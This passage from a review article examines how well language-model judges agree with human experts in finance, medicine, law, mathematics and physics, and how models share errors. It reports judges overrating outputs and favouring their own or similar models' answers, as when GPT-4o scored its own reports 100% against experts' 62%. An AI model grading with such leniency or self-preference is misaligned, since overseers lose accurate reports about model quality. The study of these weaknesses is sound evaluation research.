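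Larger judges did better in *ProfBench*, up to a point. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.68 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.76, but the full GPT-4.1 was no better than the mini version. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar need for larger judges when evaluating daily drilling reports from the oil and gas industry. A model turned sensor data into short sentences, and judges compared each sentence with a reference. In one example, the reference described a 12¼-inch assembly between 6,213 and 6,401 feet, while the output gave a 12½-inch hole between 6,250 and 6,350 feet. A drilling engineer needs the right numbers, even if the two sentences sound alike to a layperson.

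Benzine and colleagues tried three ways of scoring. The judge gave a single overall score, scored eight weighted criteria and combined them itself, or scored the criteria and left the arithmetic to an external program. Only judges with at least 70 billion parameters kept track of the numbers and technical terms. For them, instructions distilled from expert annotators worked much better than a minimal prompt. The detailed instructions made smaller judges perform worse, because an error on one criterion went into the total with a fixed weight. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* reports that even large judges' reliability shifted substantially when the prompt or the way of combining scores changed. The weights also reflect a professional choice to base half of the score on whether the main operation was right, so a sentence could have the wrong depth and still score well.

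*Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation* (Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues, 2025) compared a language-model judge with the formulas such judges replaced, using 113 questions from prospective students at a Polish university. Three experts with reference answers rated the answers of five models from 1 to 5. On these factual questions with known answers, the judge came closer to the experts' scores than either ROUGE or BERTScore, a metric that compares the meaning of words as well as their form. The judge's scores still differed significantly from the experts' (p = 0.011). Its largest error was to overrate GPT-4o, giving it an average of 0.70 compared with the experts' 0.535, although GPT-4o had replied "I don't know" to 62 of the questions. The statistical test compares the general level of two sets of scores, so it doesn't show whether the judge and the experts preferred the same answers.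 Balsamski and colleagues had not yet calculated how well the experts agreed with each other.

Checking facts can be harder for a language-model judge than assessing legal reasoning. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 model-written appeal judgments. The language-model judge's scores had a rank correlation with theirs of 0.77 for the consistency of the verdict, 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.63 for the application of the law, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts. One possible reason is that checking the facts of an appeal means going back through a long case record.

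### Written criteria and overall preference

The *GDPval* grader had the least specific task in the table, and its agreement was five percentage points below the experts'. The gap is proportionally larger after subtracting chance agreement. Graders gave 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the average difference between two graders' scores. Two graders who gave each score at the same rates, but independently, would still average at least 50% agreement. The experts were at most 20.8 points above chance and the grader at most 15.7, about a quarter less.

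The grader, itself an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues relate this to evidence that models favour their own answers. But experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. The grader couldn't reliably assess 12 of the 220 public tasks because of limits unrelated to professional knowledge, such as having no internet access and running only one programming language. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main method of grading.

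Criteria help a great deal when the judge would otherwise have to decide what matters. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a detailed rubric raised the correlation between judge and expert scores from 0.20 to 0.62. In *ICBCBench* (2026), judges with expert-written rubrics for financial reports had a rank correlation of 0.643 with the experts, about the same as the experts had with each other (0.638) on the same filtered set of ratings. A rubric doesn't remove leniency, though, and the *FrontierFinance* judge still overrated model outputs when using one. In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two experts and several judges filled in the same questionnaire about computer-generated peacebuilding reports. The experts gave GPT-4o's reports 62% of the available points and LLaMA's 64%. GPT-4o, as the judge, gave its own reports 100% and LLaMA's 93%.

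Measured agreement also depends on whether experts mark the work themselves or review the judge's marks. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders first scored answers independently and then reviewed the automatic grading. They found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, but only 40% of the judge's scores were within ten percentage points of a grader's own score, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. Approval is a much weaker test than independent marking because an expert may accept a score they would not have given.

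### Lenient and strict judges in medicine

Many favourable studies report correlations, which don't measure leniency. A judge that scored every output two points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between physicians' scores for clinical intake notes and a judge's. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 between automatic scores for 72 professional research reports and the average of three experts' scores. Both results suggest that a judge can put outputs in roughly the right order, but they don't show whether it would reject a dangerous one.

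Studies disagree on whether judges are more lenient or stricter than experts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 answers to questions that left out necessary information. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 answers that the stricter of two independent clinicians rejected, and rejected only one that this clinician accepted. Judges from Anthropic, Google and xAI also erred toward leniency. The two clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47, and using the stricter one as the standard makes any judge look more lenient, so the shared leniency is more informative than the size of the gap.

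In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), by contrast, a panel of judges scored clinical safety almost one point lower than licensed clinicians did. The paper's main measure counts two scores as agreeing if they are within one point of each other, so it can easily miss a systematic difference of that size. On this measure, the judges agreed with clinicians 79–93% of the time, and the clinicians agreed with each other 63–93% of the time.

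The choice of judge may matter as much as the field. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested current judges on five clinical tasks. On emergency-room cases, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, slightly more than the 88% between physicians. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Gemini reached 68% while Claude and GPT-5 reached only 28–30%, and GPT-5's average score was 15 points below the physicians'. No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. Many studies test one judge on one task, and such a study could have found almost any of these results. In its summary of earlier work, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge separately on every criterion. It cites a comparison of five judges in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

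### Legal grading and the Polish appeal exam

Legal experts often differ widely over marks, which can make a judge's average look better than its individual verdicts. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, but the reviewers' marks for a single solution typically spanned 23.9 points. GPT-5.4-mini passed the alternative annotator test, a statistical check of whether a judge can replace a human rater, on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by models. Its correlation with the expert on whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The difference is tentative because there were only five reviewers, but it suggests that checking a judge on students' exam papers may not be enough if it will be used to grade models.

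Other legal benchmarks either don't report how well experts agree with each other or don't use experts at all. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal answer grading, lists examples of both. *Magis-Bench* (2026) used four language-model judges on Brazilian exams for magistrates, and they ranked the evaluated models almost identically (W = 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Magis-Bench* interprets this as a sign that the judges respond to real differences in quality. That may be true, but judges with the same blind spots would agree just as closely, and only a comparison with examiners' marks could show which explanation is right.

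The widest gap between a language-model judge and experts comes from a study in Poland. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a ruling on the same case. The official examining committee marked the rulings, and so did GPT-4o, which had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

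| Author of the ruling | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three rulings, but the committee failed them all and said that serious errors would have disqualified them anyway. The marks for style and language were much closer. GPT-4o gave each ruling 8 out of 10, and the committee gave them 7, 7 and 3. The committee members admitted that the rulings had looked sound at first glance. GPT-4o also gave the three rulings similar scores. It scored Bielik's within five points of the best, although the committee called that ruling unintelligible in places.

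This comparison covers one case with three rulings and uses a model judge from 2024, so it can't establish how often model judges fail in law. The committee gave a single joint mark, which doesn't show how far its members disagreed. Its reported comments are also not entirely consistent, since it faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when there should have been three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. But such errors could hardly explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

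The cause of the gap is unknown, as in any study that only compares two verdicts. GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, so it did not have to work out the case. It may still have lacked the knowledge of Polish procurement law needed to detect that a ruling cited an article that doesn't exist. It may also have interpreted the criteria differently from the committee. It was instructed to check whether a ruling used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", and a ruling could seem to satisfy this by repeating the provisions named in the exam paper, but the committee wanted the provisions interpreted. GPT-4o may share errors with GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company, but it scored Bielik, a Polish model, just as leniently. Or it may have detected the faults and given high marks anyway. Karp and colleagues could have tested this by asking GPT-4o, in a new session, whether each cited article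 existed and supported the ruling, but they stopped after collecting the scores.

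## Tests with known answers

Experts can disagree with each other, so when a judge disagrees with an expert, there is some doubt about which is wrong. A test with known answers removes most of that doubt. The experimenter has the judge grade answers already known to be right or wrong, based on a calculation, an exam key or a planted error, and counts the judge's mistakes. The experimenter can also ask the judge the same questions to see whether it can answer them correctly.

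A test with known answers must include both faulty and sound ones. In *Magis-Bench*, the study of Brazilian exams for magistrates, the four judges gave near-perfect marks to answers that a model had written with access to the official marking criteria. This is a useful check that the judges don't reject good work, but it doesn't measure how often they correctly reject faulty work (the true negative rate).

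### Questions the judge cannot answer

In the 2023 mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's grading failures fell from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20 when it had its own reference solution. This method only helps if the judge can solve the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it can't.

Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the set that Zheng and colleagues had used. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The professionals who had written the finance questions also marked the answers to them. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict, then had five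 of the models judge the rest. Because each judge had also answered the questions, they could separate its verdicts on questions it had answered correctly from those on questions it had got wrong.

The table gives the kappa between judge and experts when the judge had to pick which of two answers was correct. "Solved" means the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | No reference, solved | No reference, not solved | Expert reference, solved | Expert reference, not solved |
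|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it had failed, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. An expert reference raised GPT-4o's score on the same questions from 0.30 to 0.83, which shows that GPT-4o had mostly lacked the right answer to compare responses with. Without this result, the judges' poor grading could also be explained by some questions being hard for everyone and attracting subtler wrong answers.

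The real effect of being able to solve a question is probably larger than the table suggests. Krumdick and colleagues classed each question as solved or unsolved from a single attempt, so a question that a model gets right half the time could land in either group.

When the judge graded a single answer as correct or incorrect, the pattern on unsolved questions was the same, with GPT-4o's kappa rising from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with one. On solved questions, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.59. This is odd, because a judge with an expert reference should grade the questions it understands at least as well as the ones it doesn't. Part of the reason is probably that most models answer the easier questions correctly, and kappa tends to be low when one label dominates. The experts also marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, so a judge that mainly compared final results would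 have accepted some answers the experts rejected.

### Wrong and incomplete references

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference before choosing between two answers, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved. On questions it had not solved, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because it compared the answers with its own wrong one. The advice to let a judge solve the problem first therefore works on questions the judge can solve, which it already judges better without a reference.

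Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges reference answers that people had edited to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa of the five judges was 0.69 with an expert reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not lower kappa (0.50). The judges mostly followed the wrong reference and rejected correct answers. They sometimes noticed the error and graded the answer correctly, but most of their departures from the reference were mistakes, such as claiming that an answer matched it when it did not.

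GPT-4o's own answers worked almost as well as the experts' (0.61) once a person had checked that they were correct. An expert who only has time to check reference answers can therefore still make a judge much more reliable.

Correct references shift the errors toward wrongly rejecting answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes against official answers. Out of every 100 answers, the judge wrongly accepted 0.9 and wrongly rejected 10.8, which gives a true negative rate of about 97% and a true positive rate of 85%. Many of the wrongly rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific. Two of the paper's authors, without specialised legal training, supplied the human verdicts by reading the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The judge had the law in front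 of it and was making a comparison that a careful layperson could also make, so its low rate of false acceptance is weak evidence of how it would grade legal answers unaided.

References can also be correct but incomplete. A question may have several good answers, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges working only from references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake. These correlated errors come from the references, not from what the judges learned in training.

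### JudgeBench

The finance questions are a small set in one field. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test built from existing exam questions, puzzles, mathematics problems and programming tasks with known solutions. GPT-4o answered each question several times. Tan and colleagues kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers came from GPT-4o, so a judge could not rely on differences in style. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge in subjects such as physics, chemistry and law.

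Each judge read every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. It scored a point only if it chose the right answer both times, or once with a tie on the other reading. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first.

Tan and colleagues describe the first result as no better than random guessing, and others often repeat this, but whether it is accurate depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that guessed separately on each reading would choose the right answer both times in 25% of pairs. A judge that guessed once per pair and kept that answer would score 50%. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right answer, its score is consistent with recognising anywhere from almost none of the right answers to about a third of them, which is poor in either case.

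Later versions of the paper added models from early 2025 that reason at length before answering. The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly with the longer prompt.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
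| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

For expert fields, the knowledge score matters more than the total. More reasoning time can help a judge solve a puzzle, but it can't supply facts the judge never learned, such as a drug interaction. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but under 5 on knowledge, which could be noise with 154 pairs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored slightly lower on knowledge than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model.

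Reasoning before giving a verdict can make a weak judge less accurate. In *SLMJury*, the test of small judges, Qwen2.5-3B judged 91% of answers to one set of mathematics problems correctly when it had to give its verdict at once, but only 80% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first also lowered the accuracy of another small model, Qwen3-4B, by a few points on mathematics, but raised it by 5 to 23 points on general tasks.

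Tan and colleagues also asked four of the judges to solve the JudgeBench questions. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lowest on both, at 40% and 47%. However, the results varied widely by subject. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but recognised the correct program in only 64% of the coding pairs. In mathematics, all four models scored higher at judging than at solving. Similar totals also don't show that judges and solvers fail on the same questions. The finance study compared results question by question, so it is better evidence that judging depends on solving.

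In a further experiment, Claude judged 64% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 45% of pairs made from its own answers. The method selects questions on which the model that wrote the answers is unreliable, so the second set was bound to be hard for Claude, whether or not it has particular trouble recognizing its own errors.

### Grading mathematical proofs

Current models can solve far harder problems than those in JudgeBench, and the more recent tests of judges use mathematical proofs. A proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step, so a judge has to follow the argument, not just compare results. The "known answer" is also less certain for proofs, because it is usually a grade given by an expert.

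*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1,300 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Mathematicians marked the proofs from 0 to 1. Where possible, two marked each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. Seven model judges then marked the same proofs using expert-revised rubrics. Their average scores were too high by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and the other three from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the strongest models available at the end of 2025.

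Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs and failed 9.8%, while the experts passed 67.7% and failed 32.3%. Even if the experts also failed every proof that Maverick failed, its true negative rate would be only about 30%.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that being good at solving problems doesn't guarantee being good at grading solutions. They may well be right, and the coding results in JudgeBench support them, but their study is a weak test of the claim. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the only model that both wrote and judged proofs. Nobody checked whether the other judges could have proved the theorems whose proofs they graded too generously.

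In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and introduced errors that should lose a particular number of points, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. This produced 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. Two experts gave the same mark in 58% of cases and differed by at most one point in 85%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested reached that kappa, although one of the two main settings gave them both the official solution and the marking scheme.

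In the same study, Ospanov and colleagues tested a method in which a model writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, devoting more attempts to the marks that look most promising. This method agreed better with the experts than the majority of 16 ordinary verdicts from the same model did. A model's ordinary verdict therefore doesn't use everything the model is able to detect. The comparison doesn't show whether the model overlooks the fault on a first reading or notices it and marks generously.

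Language-model judges of research mathematics accept some incorrect proofs and reject some acceptable ones. *LemmaBench* (2026) tested models on 240 lemmas from recent research, and the judge accepted 7% to 12.3% of the proofs, depending on the model. Mathematicians reviewed 44 accepted proofs from the September 2025 round and confirmed 67–83% of them, again depending on the model. The judge also rejected some proofs for imprecision that a mathematician would ignore.

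That a third of accepted proofs were wrong mostly reflects how rare correct proofs were, rather than gross leniency by the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 24 of 240 proofs, 18 of them correct, and the 216 it rejects are all faulty. It has rejected 97% of the 222 faulty proofs, but a quarter of the proofs it accepted are still wrong. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct when the questions are harder for the evaluated model.

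### Errors in the answer key

All of these tests assume that the answer key is correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for their mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. Other researchers had used these reference answers by default when grading with this question set.

Experts make mistakes in answer keys too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and programming tools, solved 49. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the key. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and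 in each case Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

A language-model judge would probably not have prevented this. Given the faulty solutions as references, it would have tended to reject Astra's correct answers, as the judges in the finance study did when given false references. Chandra and colleagues decided against a model judge for another reason, which was that physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways and a judge could have made mistakes in recognising them as equal. They instead rewrote the problems so that each had a numerical answer. Even then, two problems did not specify all their conventions, and the key had to allow for more than one choice of convention.

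Errors in the answer key matter most for the best models. If the key had been wrong for three of the problems that Astra solved, Astra would have scored 92% instead of 98%, and three of its four apparent errors would have been the experts' mistakes. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that solved 21 problems, would have had at most three false errors among 32. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-graded the leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations and models that were already close to the maximum score.

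Rechecking disputed answers also fails to catch mistakes that the key and the model share, because no dispute arises. Shared mistakes are unlikely with long numerical answers, but some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the key and the evaluated models were not fully independent.

### How much missing knowledge explains

The finance study allows a rough estimate of one judge's errors. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly. If the pairs it judged were spread evenly over the questions and it never declared a tie, its kappas imply the following errors per 100 pairs.

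| | No reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| 70 pairs on questions it solved | 8 | 3 |
| 30 pairs on questions it did not solve | 10–11 | 2–3 |
| Total | 18 | 5 |

A correct reference removes about 13 of the 18 errors, but GPT-4o still makes the other 5. Of the 13 removed, about 8 are on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, so missing knowledge probably explains them. The remaining 5 of the 13 are on questions that it had answered correctly, so it could find the answer but failed to use it when judging. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference removes about 3 of these.

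So missing knowledge accounts for a little under half of this judge's errors, and failure to use available knowledge for roughly another quarter. The first group may include cases where the judge had learned the same falsehood as the model it was grading, since a reference can correct a false belief as well as fill a gap. The study doesn't report whether the judge's own wrong answers matched the ones it accepted. The judges did accept wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves, especially without an expert reference, as one would expect if models repeat their own mistakes when judging.

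These figures are weaker evidence about whether judges suppress criticism, because a judge that must choose between two answers can pick the right one without finding fault with either. Better evidence comes from tests where the judge has the correct solution and still passes faulty work, as GPT-4o did with the Polish appeal rulings and some judges did with Olympiad proofs. Not knowing the answer can't explain those failures, though the judges may still have missed the faults.

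## Statistics of errors that models share

The finance study by Krumdick and colleagues did not establish how often judges accepted a wrong answer because they would have given the same answer themselves. Multiple-choice leaderboards record which option each model chose on each question, so researchers can compare the wrong answers of hundreds of models.

### Choosing the same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two such leaderboards. One, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, held the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

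| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong options were picked at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |
| Increase for models from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase for the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

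The random level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. The three increases come from a regression, which estimates each feature's effect while holding the others fixed.

Sharing a company or an architecture affects agreement between models less than one might expect. Agreement exceeds chance by about 30 points on Hugging Face and 27 on HELM, and most of that excess remains when the models come from different companies. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. On HELM, accuracy affects agreement much more than company does.

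A few pairs of models agree so closely in their errors that they probably have more in common than similar training text. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is built on the other, agreed on 97% of such questions.

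### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

Suppose a judge and a weaker model answer the same 100 four-option questions. The judge is right on 80 and the model on 60.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 55 | 25 |
| Judge wrong | 5 | 15 |

If the judge marks an answer as correct whenever it matches its own, the model gets credit for the 55 questions that both got right. It also gets credit for any of the 15 double failures on which both gave the same wrong answer. If that happens on 9 of them, the judged accuracy is 64% and the true accuracy is 60%. At the chance level of one third, it happens on 5, and the judged accuracy is 60%. In general, the judge overrates the model by

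(questions on which both give the same wrong answer) − (questions that only the model gets right)

which is 9 − 5 = 4 in the first case and 5 − 5 = 0 in the second.

The second term explains why judges underrate stronger models. Suppose the same judge assesses a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, 75 of which the judge also gets right. The judge then rejects 15 correct answers. If the two give the same wrong answer on 3 of the 5 questions they both miss, the judged accuracy is 78%, 12 points too low. The true accuracies of the two evaluated models differ by 30 points, but their judged accuracies differ by only 14.

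Overrating also depends on the judge and the weaker model tending to miss the same questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 48 questions, only the weaker model on 12, and neither on 8. Even if they gave the same wrong answer on 5 of those 8, the weaker model would score only 53%, below its true 60%.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the leaderboard data. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. But Kim and colleagues used one model's choices as the answer key for the others, so no judge read or graded an answer. A model that reads a full answer may recognise a correct solution it could not have produced, or accept a wrong one because it is well written.

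### Judges and the models most similar to them

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the answers. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Plain agreement is a poor one, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

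κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, adds up these products over all the options, and then averages the sums over the questions. This takes account of how confident each model is as well as which option it prefers. The expected agreement c_exp is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

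c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × (average of 1/(number of options − 1))

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option.

In the 100-question example, if both models are fully confident in every answer, c_obs is 0.64 and c_exp is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4/3, or about 0.51. CAPA is then 0.27. If the models shared only 5 wrong answers, the number expected by chance, CAPA would still be 0.19, because they answer the same questions correctly more often than independent models would. A positive CAPA therefore doesn't prove that two models have learned the same falsehoods.

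Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions across 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They calculated model similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. The judges were Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble a capable judge more. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, with larger judges mostly at the lower end. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B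 had been right on 41% of questions in multiple-choice form and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%.

This result is closer to real judging than the leaderboard comparison, but it controls for multiple-choice accuracy, which is an imperfect guide to accuracy in free text. Some real differences in quality may therefore remain, and these would look like favouritism. Goel and colleagues say that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

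Differences in the types of fault that models produce can also make a judge appear to favour its own model family. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges at first seemed to favour clinical action sequences from their own family, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of fault. Some families' outputs evidently contained faults that were harder to detect.

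### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. The nine judges, which dated from 2024 and 2025 and came from seven model families, included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the correct answer.

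Kohli recorded each judge's verdict as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then calculated the correlation between every two judges. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For this panel, n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The average of the nine judges' errors is thus about as noisy as an average over two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, since n_eff can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

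Kohli repeated the test on two similar sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. The last column of the table shows the estimated accuracy the majority vote would have if judges with the same error rates made errors independently.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
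| Sentence pairs, main set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main set, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If the judges' errors were independent, all nine would almost never agree on a wrong label. A unanimous verdict was still much more reliable than an ordinary majority vote, which was wrong 28% of the time.

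Comparing a panel with its best member understates the panel's practical value, because identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, so the majority vote scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly chosen judge would on average.

Choosing judges from different families made little difference. The correlation was 0.437 between two judges from OpenAI, 0.435 between two from Meta, and 0.389 on average between judges from different families. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

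A panel can outperform its best single judge even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The average correlation was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. In this study, correlations were higher within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), probably because many of the combinations within a family were the same model with a different prompt. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, six judges together scored about 0.85 for telling faulty action sequences from sound ones, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge.

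### A different kind of judge with the same errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests whether a judge built differently would make different mistakes, using runs from September and October 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so it can't reason before reaching a verdict. The paper compares one such model, Jev, with three current language-model judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four applied the same criteria to the same texts, which included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

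The paper selected the 12 errors Jev had been most confident about in each of the seven sets of texts with graded scales, 84 in all. The three language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong mark to other texts with the same criterion and human label. This baseline is stricter than chance, and it means that a general tendency to mark too low can't explain the gap. More expensive models from the same families as the judges repeated 94.8% of the errors.

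A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result, with 86.5% of verdicts repeating its errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. On HealthBench, where physicians supplied the labels, the figure was 44.4%, compared with an expected 24.8%. The Decider's training data included examples labelled by a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna, so some of its agreement with Luna may be a form of preference leakage.

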